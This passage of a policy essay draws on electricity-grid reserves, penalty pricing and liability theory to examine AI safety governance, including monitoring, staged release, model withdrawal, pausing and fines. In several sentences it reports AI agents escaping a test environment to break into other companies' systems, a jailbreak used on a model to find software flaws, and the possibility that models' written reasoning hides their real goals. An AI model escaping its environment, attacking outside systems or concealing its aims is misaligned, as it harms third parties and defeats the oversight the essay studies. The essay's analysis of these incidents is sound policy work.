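| 99th | 2,330 MW | 88 |
| 99.9th | 3,090 MW | 9 |

Covering rarer errors gets steadily more expensive. Moving from the 97.5th percentile to the 99.9th takes another 1,130 megawatts, which would be needed in only about 219 hours of the year. Extreme forecast errors also tend to be more common than a bell curve implies, so the reserve figures in the bottom rows are probably too low.

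California's grid operator, CAISO (2023), reported that for several years its staff had manually raised the demand forecast to bring in extra capacity. It designed imbalance reserves to reduce the need for this. According to ESIG's *An Imbalance Reserve Product to Manage Uncertainty* (2024), CAISO collects past errors between the day-ahead and real-time markets and estimates their 97.5th percentile for shortages and their 2.5th percentile for surpluses. It uses quantile regression, which minimises the pinball loss described earlier and lets the reserve vary with conditions.

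CAISO's Department of Market Monitoring thinks California can hold less reserve. In CAISO's *Comments on 3/24 DAME Configurable Parameters Working Group* (2026), the department points out that the operator uses the 75th percentile or lower on the vast majority of days when it makes a similar adjustment for uncertainty. The department expects lower requirements to prevent needlessly high prices without adding much risk. In the example above, the 75th percentile requires about a third as much reserve as the 97.5th. A month later, CAISO DMM (2026) suggested that the operator consider going even lower, depending on market results.

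A record of forecast errors may not include the sudden failure of a large plant, so operators plan for that separately. HOPS's *Pravila dimenzioniranja FRR a u LFC bloku SHB* sets the reserve rules for Slovenia, Croatia, and Bosnia and Herzegovina under EU regulation. The reserves must cover past imbalances at least 99% of the time, and the operators also size them against the loss of the largest single generating unit. When an imbalance exceeds the reserves, an operator can import power, call on slower plants or, as a last resort, disconnect customers.

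### Scheduling with the errors in mind

An operator can also allow for forecast errors when it chooses the schedule. *Modeling the Impact of Imbalance Costs on Generating Expansion of Stochastic Units* (Pineda and Morales, 2014) compares two ways of clearing a day-ahead market. Conventional clearing finds the cheapest schedule for the expected wind output. Stochastic clearing minimises the expected cost of the schedule plus later corrections across many possible outcomes.

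Suppose demand in one hour is 200 megawatt-hours, and wind will supply either 140 or 60 with equal probability. A coal plant costs $30 per megawatt-hour, but the operator must fix its output a day ahead. A gas plant costs $80 and can start at short notice. The operator can curtail surplus wind for free.

Conventional clearing uses the expected wind output of 100 megawatt-hours and schedules another 100 from coal, for $3,000. Half the time the wind falls 40 short, and gas fills the gap for $3,200. The expected cost is 3,000 + 0.5 × 3,200 = $4,600. Stochastic clearing schedules 140 from coal, for $4,200, and never needs the gas plant. It is $400 cheaper on average, even though it schedules only 60 of the 100 megawatt-hours of wind forecast.

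Stochastic unit commitment applies this method to the choice of which plants to switch on. The operator's software draws up scenarios with probabilities and looks for a single start-up plan that works in all of them. It calculates how each plant would run in each scenario, then picks the plan with the lowest total of start-up costs and average running costs. This calculation also determines the size of the reserve, so nobody has to set it separately. The quality of the plan depends on the scenarios, but using many of them makes the problem slow to solve.

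### The British power cut of August 2019

On 9 August 2019 lightning struck a transmission line north of London. Hornsea One, an offshore wind farm, and Little Barford, a gas plant, lost output almost at once, and many small generators on local networks disconnected. The system lost nearly 1,900 megawatts in total. The operator was holding about 1,000 megawatts in reserve, an amount based on the largest single loss it had to plan for.

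The frequency fell to 48.8 hertz, the level at which automatic equipment starts to cut off customers to save the rest of the grid. More than a million customers lost power. Supplies returned within about 45 minutes, but rail passengers faced much longer delays. In January 2020, Ofgem, the British energy regulator, reported that the two large generators had failed to stay connected after the lightning strike, and that the combined loss of the large and small generators had triggered the power cut. It recommended a review of how much reserve the standards require.

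The reserve would have covered the loss of either large generator alone, but it was too small because one event disabled several plants at once. AI companies' forecasts can also fail together, since they tend to be wrong in the same direction.

Such failures are rare, so electricity markets can leave payment until afterwards. When a producer misses its schedule, the miss usually only costs money, because someone else has already prevented the physical harm. If an AI developer exceeded a limit on dangerous capability and then paid a penalty, the danger would remain unless someone had prepared for it in the same way.

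### What could play this part for AI

Five measures could do some of the work of reserves and system operators. The table gives their state in late 2026.

| Measure | Does it exist? | How fast does it act? | Who controls it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards built in advance | Yes, with no agreed standard for how strong | Immediately, if they recognise the threat | The developer |
| Staged release | Yes, case by case | From the day of release | The developer, sometimes at a government's request |
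| Live monitoring | In part | Within about an hour at OpenAI | The developer |
| Withdrawal of a model | Yes, unless the weights are public | Within a day | The developer or a government |
| Agreed power to slow development | No | Unknown | Nobody |

In the month before it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests. Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Using a larger margin resembles holding reserves at a higher percentile. It stops more attacks but also refuses more customers who have harmless coding questions.

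A developer could also use percentiles to decide when safeguards should be ready. Suppose it thinks a dangerous ability has a 5% chance of appearing within ten months and a 50% chance of appearing within two years. Safeguards planned for the two-year mark then have an even chance of being late. If each month of lateness does 19 times as much damage as a month of finishing early, the best date under the newsvendor rule is the 5th percentile, ten months from now. Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress, so the developer's own estimate of that percentile may well be too late.

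**Staged release.** Fable 5 went on general sale, while Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Governments have also influenced staged releases. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A staged release gives defenders time with a model before attackers can use it, but it doesn't protect against accidents inside the company, which can happen before any release.

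**Live monitoring.** In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had left their test environment and broken into other companies' systems. It has since tightened its monitoring, which had not covered every training run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that check a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a flag. If staff can't rule out a serious breach within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the run.

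An hour is very slow by power grid standards, but it could be fast enough to stop an AI-run cyberattack. GPT-6.2 Astra took about five hours to complete the UK AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range, so a monitor could have stopped the attack if it detected it near the start, but not in the fifth hour. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring system uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of the activity it monitors, an ongoing expense much like that of holding reserves.

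Some of this monitoring depends on the model's written reasoning. In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, Forlini (2026) mentions research showing that such reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real goals. OpenAI said it had designed its training to reduce that risk.

OpenAI also does its own monitoring, and the staff who decide whether to pause a run work for the company that wants it finished. PJM, by contrast, doesn't own the plants it directs and loses no sales when it tells one to stop.

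The clearest test came on 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. It restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after the government lifted the order.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had used a jailbreak, a technique for bypassing safeguards, to make Fable 5 identify software flaws. Anthropic tested weaker models and found they could identify the same flaws. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases. The company also said that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process. Anthropic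 had an obvious commercial interest in this dispute, but it did fix the problem. Its new classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, though it also refuses harmless requests more often.

The episode showed that a developer can withdraw a model quickly, but there was no agreed trigger for doing so. Anthropic had to cut off everyone over a flaw whose seriousness it disputed. British grid equipment starts disconnecting customers when the frequency falls to 48.8 hertz, a level that engineers chose long before the lightning strike, and it disconnects only some of them.

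Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a severity scale for jailbreaks. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start putting protections in place as soon as it confirms the severity.

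### A power to slow development

Slowing AI development resembles curtailment on the grid, where an operator can order a wind farm to reduce its output even when the farm's owner is not at fault. New York compensates some producers for the loss. AI has no operator with this authority and no such payment.

A company can slow its own development, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2026. It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August. Forlini reports that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety. Its competitors had no obligation to slow down too, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that Anthropic saw no need to. OpenAI says a further pause in September hurt its competitive position.

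By then the companies had spent months asking for a shared mechanism. On 4 June Anthropic called for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Within days, OpenAI proposed an international organisation that could slow frontier development when needed, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

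In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories warned that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing progress. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, stresses that they did not ask any company to slow down at that point.

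They also disagreed about what the tools should be. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes from their personal comments. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to begin designing them voluntarily before the government stepped in.

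In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow the improvement of their models. Under his three steps, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek a global agreement. Anthropic has committed to giving evaluators this access. Amodei says some of the coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

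These evaluators would check safety practices and report incidents, much as supervisors do inside some banks. That would give them something like a grid operator's view of the system, but Amodei's outline doesn't give them an operator's power to issue orders.

*Coordinated pausing*, an older proposal by Alaga and Schuett, recommends that when a developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the developer pause some of its work and other developers pause related work. They resume once they have put adequate precautions in place. This would spread the burden of stopping across competitors, but it depends on tests good enough to detect the danger and on companies reporting failures honestly.

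In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), state legislators urged companies to negotiate a joint framework immediately, without waiting for the federal government, and to let third parties verify it. OpenAI later proposed limits based on perplexity, which could serve as a measure, but the proposal does not provide enforcement. In mid-November, Leicht (2026) wrote in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing would mean in practice. He warned that policymakers might adopt a flawed version in a crisis if nobody designed a better one first.

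The US government may not want the power. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "we can't pause" because China wouldn't. His objection applies most strongly to a pause by American companies alone. The July signatories share that concern, so they asked for an international effort.

### Models that nobody can recall

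Every measure in the table except advance safeguards requires the developer to control the model, and those safeguards are weaker once the developer gives up control. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, run the model privately and train away its refusals. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* concludes that the developer then permanently loses the ability to monitor all use, restrict access or withdraw the model.

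Some users value open models because they can keep their data private, adapt the model and build on it without worrying that its maker will change or remove it. A company that relied on Fable 5 in June had no such assurance. AISI also notes that open weights make some kinds of safety research possible.

The leading open models trail the closed ones by months, and estimates depend on the ability measured. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months in October 2026. For general ability, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated how long ago a public closed model had first reached each leading open model's score. On 3 December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap grows by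 a day every day until a better open model appears. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true gap longer.

AISI calls the time by which open models trail closed ones in hacking ability preparation time, because defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before open models catch up. Open models may also be cheaper to use. In AISI's tests earlier in 2026, one long attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model that got about as far as Opus 4.5. AISI cautioned that the gap might change after closed models suddenly improved that spring.

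Preparation time is like a reserve that shrinks as open models catch up. A company can withhold a dangerous closed model from the public, but if an open model matches it six months later, the company's promise no longer protects anyone from that ability. Slowing only the closed developers could shorten the preparation time. If open models kept improving at their recent pace while the closed frontier stood still, Kimi's developer could close a 93-day gap in about three months. An agreement to slow down would therefore need to cover open developers near the frontier, many of which are Chinese.

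### Harms that people can correct later

Many AI harms develop slowly enough for people to notice and respond. A hiring tool may turn away qualified applicants, or a chatbot may give poor financial advice. These mistakes can hurt people badly, but regulators can investigate a pattern of complaints, order changes and make the company compensate those affected. Holding back every model that might cause such harm would also delay the models' benefits. In these cases, settling afterwards may be better than keeping an expensive reserve.

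The Fable 5 jailbreak supports this view. Researchers found a gap, and Anthropic closed it within three weeks and knew of no resulting harm. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed the July statement because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one.

Amodei acknowledges that OpenAI's July incident hurt nobody and caused little economic damage, but he worries about the same behaviour in a stronger system. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He already favours slowing down, and forecasts of AI progress have often been wrong. But if such an attack happened, nobody could wait for a year of complaints before responding.

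Developers could therefore reserve the most expensive preparations for harms that unfold within hours or that nobody can undo, such as a major cyberattack, the release of a biological weapon or the publication of dangerous weights. But it is hard to know which abilities could cause such harms before models have them. AI models solved the UK institute's hardest cyber range sooner than its designers expected, so a developer that waits for proof of danger to start on safeguards may not finish them in time.

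## Settling afterwards: payments, fines and their limits

After reserves cover a producer's missed schedule, the market operator calculates the cost and bills the producer. An AI developer that breaks a published commitment may face a fine instead. In California, the largest fine for one violation equals about 11 minutes of a leading developer's revenue.

### How electricity markets price a miss

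Britain bases its price for deviations on what the system operator paid to correct them. When the country is short of power, the operator buys extra output, and the price for every shortfall in that half-hour is based on the most expensive megawatt-hour it needed. A shortfall that costs little on a mild night can therefore be very expensive on a winter evening when supply is tight.

Some American grids outside the organised markets charge a penalty for larger deviations from schedule. Under FERC's Order No. 890, from 2007, a generator pays the replacement cost for deviations up to 1.5% of its schedule, 110% for the part between 1.5% and 7.5%, and 125% for anything beyond. Small plants get minimum allowances in megawatts. Suppose a gas plant schedules 400 megawatt-hours and delivers 360, and replacement power costs $60 per megawatt-hour. The plant pays $360 for the first 6 missing megawatt-hours,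 $1,584 for the next 24 and $750 for the last 10. The total of $2,694 is $294 more than the cost of the replacement power. A wind farm would pay slightly less, because the order exempts weather-dependent plants from the 125% rate.

Shortage pricing also charges for the risk of a power cut. Britain puts a value of £6,000 on each megawatt-hour that customers want but can't get, and multiplies this by the estimated probability that supply will run short. A 10% probability gives £600 per megawatt-hour, which can raise the price of deviations even if the plants that filled the gap were cheap.

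New England separately charges plants that have sold a commitment to be available in a shortage and then deliver less than their share. The rate has been $9,337 per megawatt-hour since June 2025. If the grid needs 80% of all the capacity committed, a plant with a 100-megawatt commitment must deliver 80 megawatts. If it delivers 50 for an hour, it pays 30 × $9,337 = $280,110.

The money from these charges mostly stays within the market. In New England, it goes to plants that delivered more than their share, and under Order No. 890, the penalty portion goes back to customers who kept to their schedules. A civil fine, however, normally goes to the government, so a company that kept a costly promise receives none of the money when a competitor is fined for breaking one.

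Operators must also decide how large to make penalties. PJM pays some customers to be ready to cut their electricity use, which is called demand response. Voltus, a company that enrols such customers, describes PJM's plan for non-emergency events in *Proposal for Penalty Rate and Overperformance Bonus for Non-PAI Load Management Events* (2026). PJM estimated what a customer earns from its commitment per hour it is likely to be called on, and used this estimate to justify a penalty at half the emergency rate.

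Voltus (2026) had suggested multiplying the missing capacity by the daily price of capacity and the length of the event in hours, a formula based on Ontario's market. A customer that fell 2 megawatts short for four hours, at $300 per megawatt-day, would pay 2 × $300 × 4 = $2,400. Both methods base the penalty on what the customer received for its promise. Nobody pays an AI developer a separate fee for a safety promise, so a regulator would have to base the penalty on the harm or on what the developer gained by breaking the promise.

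### Late bills and unpaid ones

Settlement is much slower than delivery. Under Britain's traditional timetable, bills are revised several times as better meter data arrive, and the last routine revision comes about 14 months after delivery. Britain is cutting this to about four months as it moves customers to half-hourly metering. Garanin, an executive at Silicon Foundation, complains that US grid operators often take 30 days to settle a data centre's failure to cut its use, although the failure may destabilise the grid within seconds. He wants meter records that outsiders can verify in real time. He argues that operators buy more reserve than they need when they can't rely on data centres' promises to cut their use.

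Late corrections also cause disputes. MISO, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, found a software error in its 2025–26 capacity auction and adjusted payments by $280 million. Energy Central's *Power producers ask FERC to reverse MISO’s $280M capacity auction ‘adjustment’* reports that this effectively cut the price by 56% in MISO's southern region and 31% in the north. Producers argued that nobody may change a price after the deal is done.

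Charges can also exceed what companies can pay. During the Texas winter storm of February 2021, the price stayed at its cap of $9,000 per megawatt-hour for about four days. Brazos Electric, a cooperative that bought power for local utilities, went bankrupt with a bill of about $1.9 billion from the grid operator. After another storm in December 2022, PJM charged plants about $1.8 billion for failing to deliver. The owners contested the charges, and a settlement cut them by nearly a third.

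New England limits such losses with a stop-loss, a ceiling on what a plant can owe. Someone else must bear the cost above the ceiling, and in January 2026 FERC (2026) rejected a complaint about how the region divides that cost. The case also concerned charges on plants that were already producing all they physically could, and no penalty can get more power from such plants.

### Good performers and tougher penalties at MISO

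In October 2026 FERC approved tougher penalties for demand-side resources (customers that cut their use and generators on customers' own sites) that fail to perform in MISO's market. Two FERC commissioners urged people to monitor the rules in case they drive out resources that perform well (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves tougher MISO penalties for nonperforming demand-side resources*).

An argument over a separate MISO reform, which FERC approved in June, helps explain the worry. The reform changes accreditation, the calculation of how much capacity a resource may sell. If an emergency resource is unavailable for any hour of an event, MISO will now treat it as unavailable for the whole event. Suppose a factory offers to cut its use by 10 megawatts, and a season has five four-hour events. The factory misses one hour in each of two events. It was available for 18 of the 20 hours, or 90% of the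 time, but MISO counts only three of the five events and caps its capacity at 6 megawatts.

Commissioner Judy Chang objected to this "all-or-nothing" treatment in a dissent published by FERC. She also opposed judging emergency resources on one year of results when other resources can use three. MISO's independent market monitor had found that both periods give a similar incentive to perform, but that a single year makes the rating more erratic. Commissioner David Rosner voted for the reform because he thought it met the legal standard, but he agreed in his concurrence that it might leave significant demand response "effectively benched".

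These resources matter to MISO, which bought more than 13 gigawatts of them in its latest annual auction. Selling demand response is a sideline for a factory, so it can stop if the penalties become too unpredictable. The sellers most likely to stay are those with few other uses for their equipment and those that never expect to be tested.

Voluntary AI safety frameworks have a similar weakness. Critics can hold a company to a precise promise more easily than to a promise to act "appropriately". Raising the penalty for broken promises without requiring a minimum of detail could therefore lead companies to make vaguer ones.

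### What AI developers face today

California's SB 53, which binds a large developer to its published framework, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for breaking that framework, failing to report a serious incident or making a prohibited false statement. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case.

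According to the California Assembly, lawmakers cut the maximum fine from $10 million while drafting the bill. They also exempted false statements that a company made in good faith and with reasonable grounds. The clause sets no daily rate, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. The Federal Power Act, by contrast, lets FERC fine an electricity company more than $1 million for each day a violation continues.

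New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The legislature passed it with maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that reduced the maximums to $1 million and $3 million. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The EU's maximum is much higher. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the AI Act to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater. Signing the code of practice is voluntary, and the code has no fines of its own. But a company that signs it and then ignores its own framework weakens its evidence that it meets its duties under the Act, and it can be fined for breaching those duties.

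The table assumes a developer with yearly revenue of $50 billion, half of Todd's July 2026 figure for OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

| Rule | Largest fine | Share of yearly revenue | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, each violation | $1 million | 0.002% | 11 minutes |
| New York, first violation | $1 million | 0.002% | 11 minutes |
| New York, later violations | $3 million | 0.006% | 32 minutes |
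| California, earlier draft | $10 million | 0.02% | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| EU | $1.5 billion | 3% | 11 days |

The producer in the first section that missed 10% of its schedule paid $600, or 15% of its day-ahead revenue for that hour. An AI developer could break its framework a hundred times, pay California's maximum fine each time, and lose 0.2% of a year's revenue. It might lose far more in legal costs, customers and staff, and those losses may deter it more than the fine does.

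An early dispute shows how hard it can be to establish a violation. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for a model with High hacking ability. OpenAI disagreed, saying the framework required those safeguards only when a model could also work autonomously for long periods. The dispute was over the meaning of a sentence OpenAI had written, and the Midas Project could not sue under the Act.

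The public may learn more from incident reports. Developers have 15 days to notify the state of a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the National Law Review. ZwillGen, a law firm, says the state must publish annual summaries of these incidents from 1 January 2027. The summaries will be anonymised, so readers may not be able to match an incident to a company's promise.

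### When a fine becomes a price

Suppose a developer has promised a month of testing before each release, and its next model will add 10% to its $50 billion of yearly revenue. Testing delays about $417 million of revenue. If the developer cared only about money, it would skip the tests and pay California's $1 million fine. Even the EU's $1.5 billion fine would deter it only if it expected at least a 28% chance of paying the full amount.

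Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine Is a Price*, tested whether a small fine could make behaviour worse. They studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock, and if they were late, a teacher had to wait with the child. After four weeks of counting late arrivals, six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then under $3, for parents more than ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing.

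Late arrivals at the six centres roughly doubled over the following weeks. When the centres dropped the fine in week 17, parents kept coming late at the higher rate. The centres without a fine had no such increase.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. Parents may have been unsure what would happen if they came late too often, and learned from the fine that the consequence was mild. Or they may have seen the teacher's wait as a favour they shouldn't abuse, until the fine made it a service they could buy. The second explanation also fits the lasting effect, since parents may have kept treating the wait as a service after it became free.

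The fine was only 0.7% of the monthly fee, and a larger one might well have worked. *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), by the same two economists, supports this. In one experiment, students answered 50 test questions for a flat fee, and some also received a payment for each correct answer. They averaged about 28 correct answers with no extra payment, 23 with 0.1 shekels per correct answer and 35 with one shekel.

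The day-care study also involved parents and teachers who knew each other, so its results may not apply well to companies. Holmås, Kjerstad and colleagues (2010) studied organisations instead. Norwegian municipalities could face fines for failing to find care places for patients ready to leave hospital. Patients stayed in hospital longer where the fines applied, and the researchers think the fines weakened the municipalities' sense of obligation. A natural experiment like this can't rule out every other difference between hospitals as a cause.

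California's maximum penalty is about 0.02% of the example developer's monthly revenue, far smaller in proportion than the day-care fine. Executives could learn from it that the legal consequence is mild, especially if staff had previously treated the framework as binding. But SB 53 also makes the breach illegal, which a price does not. In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), Robert Cooter defines a price as payment for doing something permitted and a sanction as a penalty for doing something forbidden. He recommends prices when officials know how much harm an act causes but don't know how much of it is desirable, and sanctions when they know what conduct they want but can't measure the harm.

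Charging a price for a missed electricity schedule makes sense because the operator knows the cost of replacement power. When an AI company promises something like testing a model before release, regulators know what conduct they want but have little idea how much harm a breach would cause. For such promises, penalties that rise steeply with intent and repetition would help keep companies from treating them as a fee.

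### Charges for some risks, fixed limits for others

Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) analyzes when a regulator should put a price on something and when it should fix the amount. If the regulator knew everyone's costs, both methods would give the same result. When it doesn't, the better choice depends on how quickly marginal costs and benefits change as the amount changes.

Suppose a regulator wants a developer to take 10 units of precaution. The regulator expects each unit to cost $10 more than the one before, and the tenth to cost $100 and prevent $100 of harm. Each unit actually costs either $20 more or $20 less than expected, and only the developer knows which. If the regulator charges $100 for each unit left out, the developer takes 8 units when costs are high and 12 when they are low. If the regulator fixes the amount, the developer takes 10 either way.

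The table shows the average loss compared with a perfectly informed decision.

| Harm prevented by each further unit | Loss with a charge | Loss with a fixed amount |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by $1 | $0.18 | $18.18 |
| Falls by $50 | $83.33 | $3.33 |

In the first row, a unit of precaution is worth about the same whether the developer takes 8 or 12, so it makes sense to let the developer respond to its costs. In the second, dropping from 10 units to 8 exposes people to much greater harm. Weitzman's formula gives the advantage of the charge:

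advantage = *σ*² × (*c* − *b*) / (2*c*²)

Here *σ*² is the variance of the unexpected cost (400 in the example), *c* is how fast the cost of each extra unit of precaution rises, and *b* is how fast the benefit of each extra unit falls. With *c* = 10, the charge is $18 better when *b* is 1 and $80 worse when *b* is 50.

Electricity markets charge for deviations from the schedule, which other plants can correct at a gradually rising cost, but set fixed limits on power lines, where slightly too much current can cause a failure. AI harms vary in the same way. The harm from a chatbot's poor advice probably grows roughly in line with the number of users, so a charge could work. Help with building a biological weapon may do little damage until it is good enough to succeed, and then a great deal, so a fixed limit suits that risk better.

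Weitzman's basic result assumes that surprises in cost are unrelated to surprises in benefit. Robert Stavins (1996) showed that fixed limits on quantity become more attractive relative to charges when the two rise together. That seems likely for AI, because a model that turns out stronger than expected is both more profitable to release and more dangerous. A charge set before training would then have the weakest effect on the models that most need to be restricted.

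The theory also assumes that the regulator can observe the amount it fixes, so for AI it supports limits on access over limits on test scores. It doesn't show where to set the limit, and a badly chosen limit can do more harm than an imperfect charge.

### Harms larger than the company

Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) examines companies that can't pay for all the harm they may cause. Suppose a developer could spend $2 billion to remove a 1% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. Society would benefit, because the spending prevents an expected loss of $10 billion. But if the developer can pay at most $100 billion before going bankrupt, it expects to save only $1 billion. A developer guided by money alone would not buy the protection, even if courts worked perfectly.

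If harm of size *H* has probability *p*, and the company can pay at most *W*, society would gain from any precaution that costs less than *p* × *H*, but the company has a reason to buy only those that cost less than *p* × *W*. Raising the fine above *W* doesn't give the company a reason to buy more.

FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalties* (2024) found that Ketchup Caddy, a Texas company set up to sell ketchup holders for cars, had registered customers for demand response in MISO's market without their knowledge. The company collected just over $1 million and faced $27 million in penalties, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Catches Ketchup Caddy Co. in Another Fake DR Scheme in MISO*. A company of that size is unlikely to have $27 million, so most of the penalty probably adds no deterrence.

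Leading AI developers are much richer, so Shavell's argument is weaker for harms they could pay for. It applies most strongly to catastrophes and to small companies working with powerful models. Large companies can also limit what they stand to lose by moving hazardous work into separate firms. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins (1990) estimated that companies doing this to avoid liability increased the number of small corporations in the United States by about 20% between 1967 and 1980.

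Shavell suggests using both regulation and liability. His earlier *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) identifies a major advantage of liability: companies often know more than regulators about their risks and can choose the cheapest protection. This is true of AI developers. However, their inability to pay for a catastrophe and the difficulty of tracing some harms to one model favour rules that apply beforehand.

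### Deposits and insurance

A deposit makes a promise more credible because the money is set aside in advance. A developer could place $1 billion with a trustee before releasing a model and get it back after an auditor confirmed that the developer had kept its commitments. If the deposit earns 4% in government bonds and could have earned 8% elsewhere, the developer gives up about $40 million a year. The trustee could pay out soon after a breach, without waiting for a court to collect a fine, as long as the contract defined the breach clearly.

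Electricity markets already require deposits, but these can be too small to cover a default. In PJM, GreenHat Energy bought a huge portfolio of contracts whose value depended on congestion on power lines. It defaulted in 2018 with less than $600,000 on deposit, and other market members had to cover losses of about $180 million. PJM could at least use market prices to estimate GreenHat's losses. An AI regulator would have little basis for deciding how large a deposit should be to cover a catastrophe, though it could still set one large enough to outweigh the profit from skipping a test.

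Insurance can spread a loss over more companies and reward precautions, as New York's fire insurers did with early electrical wiring. Shavell warns that insurance can weaken a company's incentive to be careful when the insurer can't observe its precautions. An insurer of AI companies would therefore need access to their tests and security controls. It would also need a record of losses to set a premium, and no such record exists for catastrophic AI accidents. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies.

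One way to deal with the lack of data is to pool losses, as the American nuclear industry does. Each reactor's owner must carry $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the other reactors contribute, which raises the total available to about $16 billion. Owners therefore have a reason to watch one another's safety. But the law caps what they owe, so the public may still bear the cost of the worst accidents. AI developers could form a similar pool, although a dozen companies would have to share each loss, whereas the nuclear industry spreads it across nearly a hundred reactors.

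### Near misses and suspension

Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes letting courts award extra damages when a smaller accident reveals that a much larger one could have happened. Suppose an AI agent causes $1 million of damage after escaping its test environment, and experts put the chance that it could have caused a $1 trillion disaster at 1 in 1,000. Extra damages equal to the expected loss from that risk would be $1 billion. A large developer could pay this, so the threat would still influence its decisions.

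The 1 in 1,000 is hard to estimate. OpenAI's escaped agents caused little damage in July 2026, and experts might differ by a factor of a hundred on how much worse the incident could have been. High charges would also give companies a reason to hide near misses. To avoid this problem, US aviation authorities generally waive penalties for accidental violations that pilots report within ten days. An AI regulator could likewise charge developers much less for incidents they report promptly, and much more for those somebody else discovers.

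A regulator can also take away a developer's permission to sell a model. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. MISO has used a milder version of this for demand response. A resource paid a penalty for its first failure and lost further capacity payments after its second.

The cost of suspension rises automatically with the size of the business. If a model brings in $20 billion a year, its developer loses about $55 million for each day of suspension, and the loss exceeds California's $1 million maximum fine after 26 minutes. Suspension also stops further misuse through the developer's own service, and it works even if the company has no money to pay a fine.

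Suspending sales also hurts customers who have done nothing wrong. When Anthropic shut off Fable 5 in June 2026, customers lost access for more than two weeks. A regulator might hesitate to suspend a product that hospitals or banks rely on, and a developer that expects this hesitation will fear the penalty less. Smaller steps, such as stopping new sign-ups or switching off the riskiest features first, are easier to use. Suspending sales doesn't affect a model that the company uses only internally. It also can't recall published weights, so a regulator would have to demand any deposit, insurance or proof of testing before the developer released them.

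## Checking for false declarations

The charges and fines described so far depend on comparing a promise with what happened. In Britain, that comparison is impossible whenever the system operator pays a wind farm to switch off, because no meter can record electricity the farm never generated.

### Payment for power that nobody could meter

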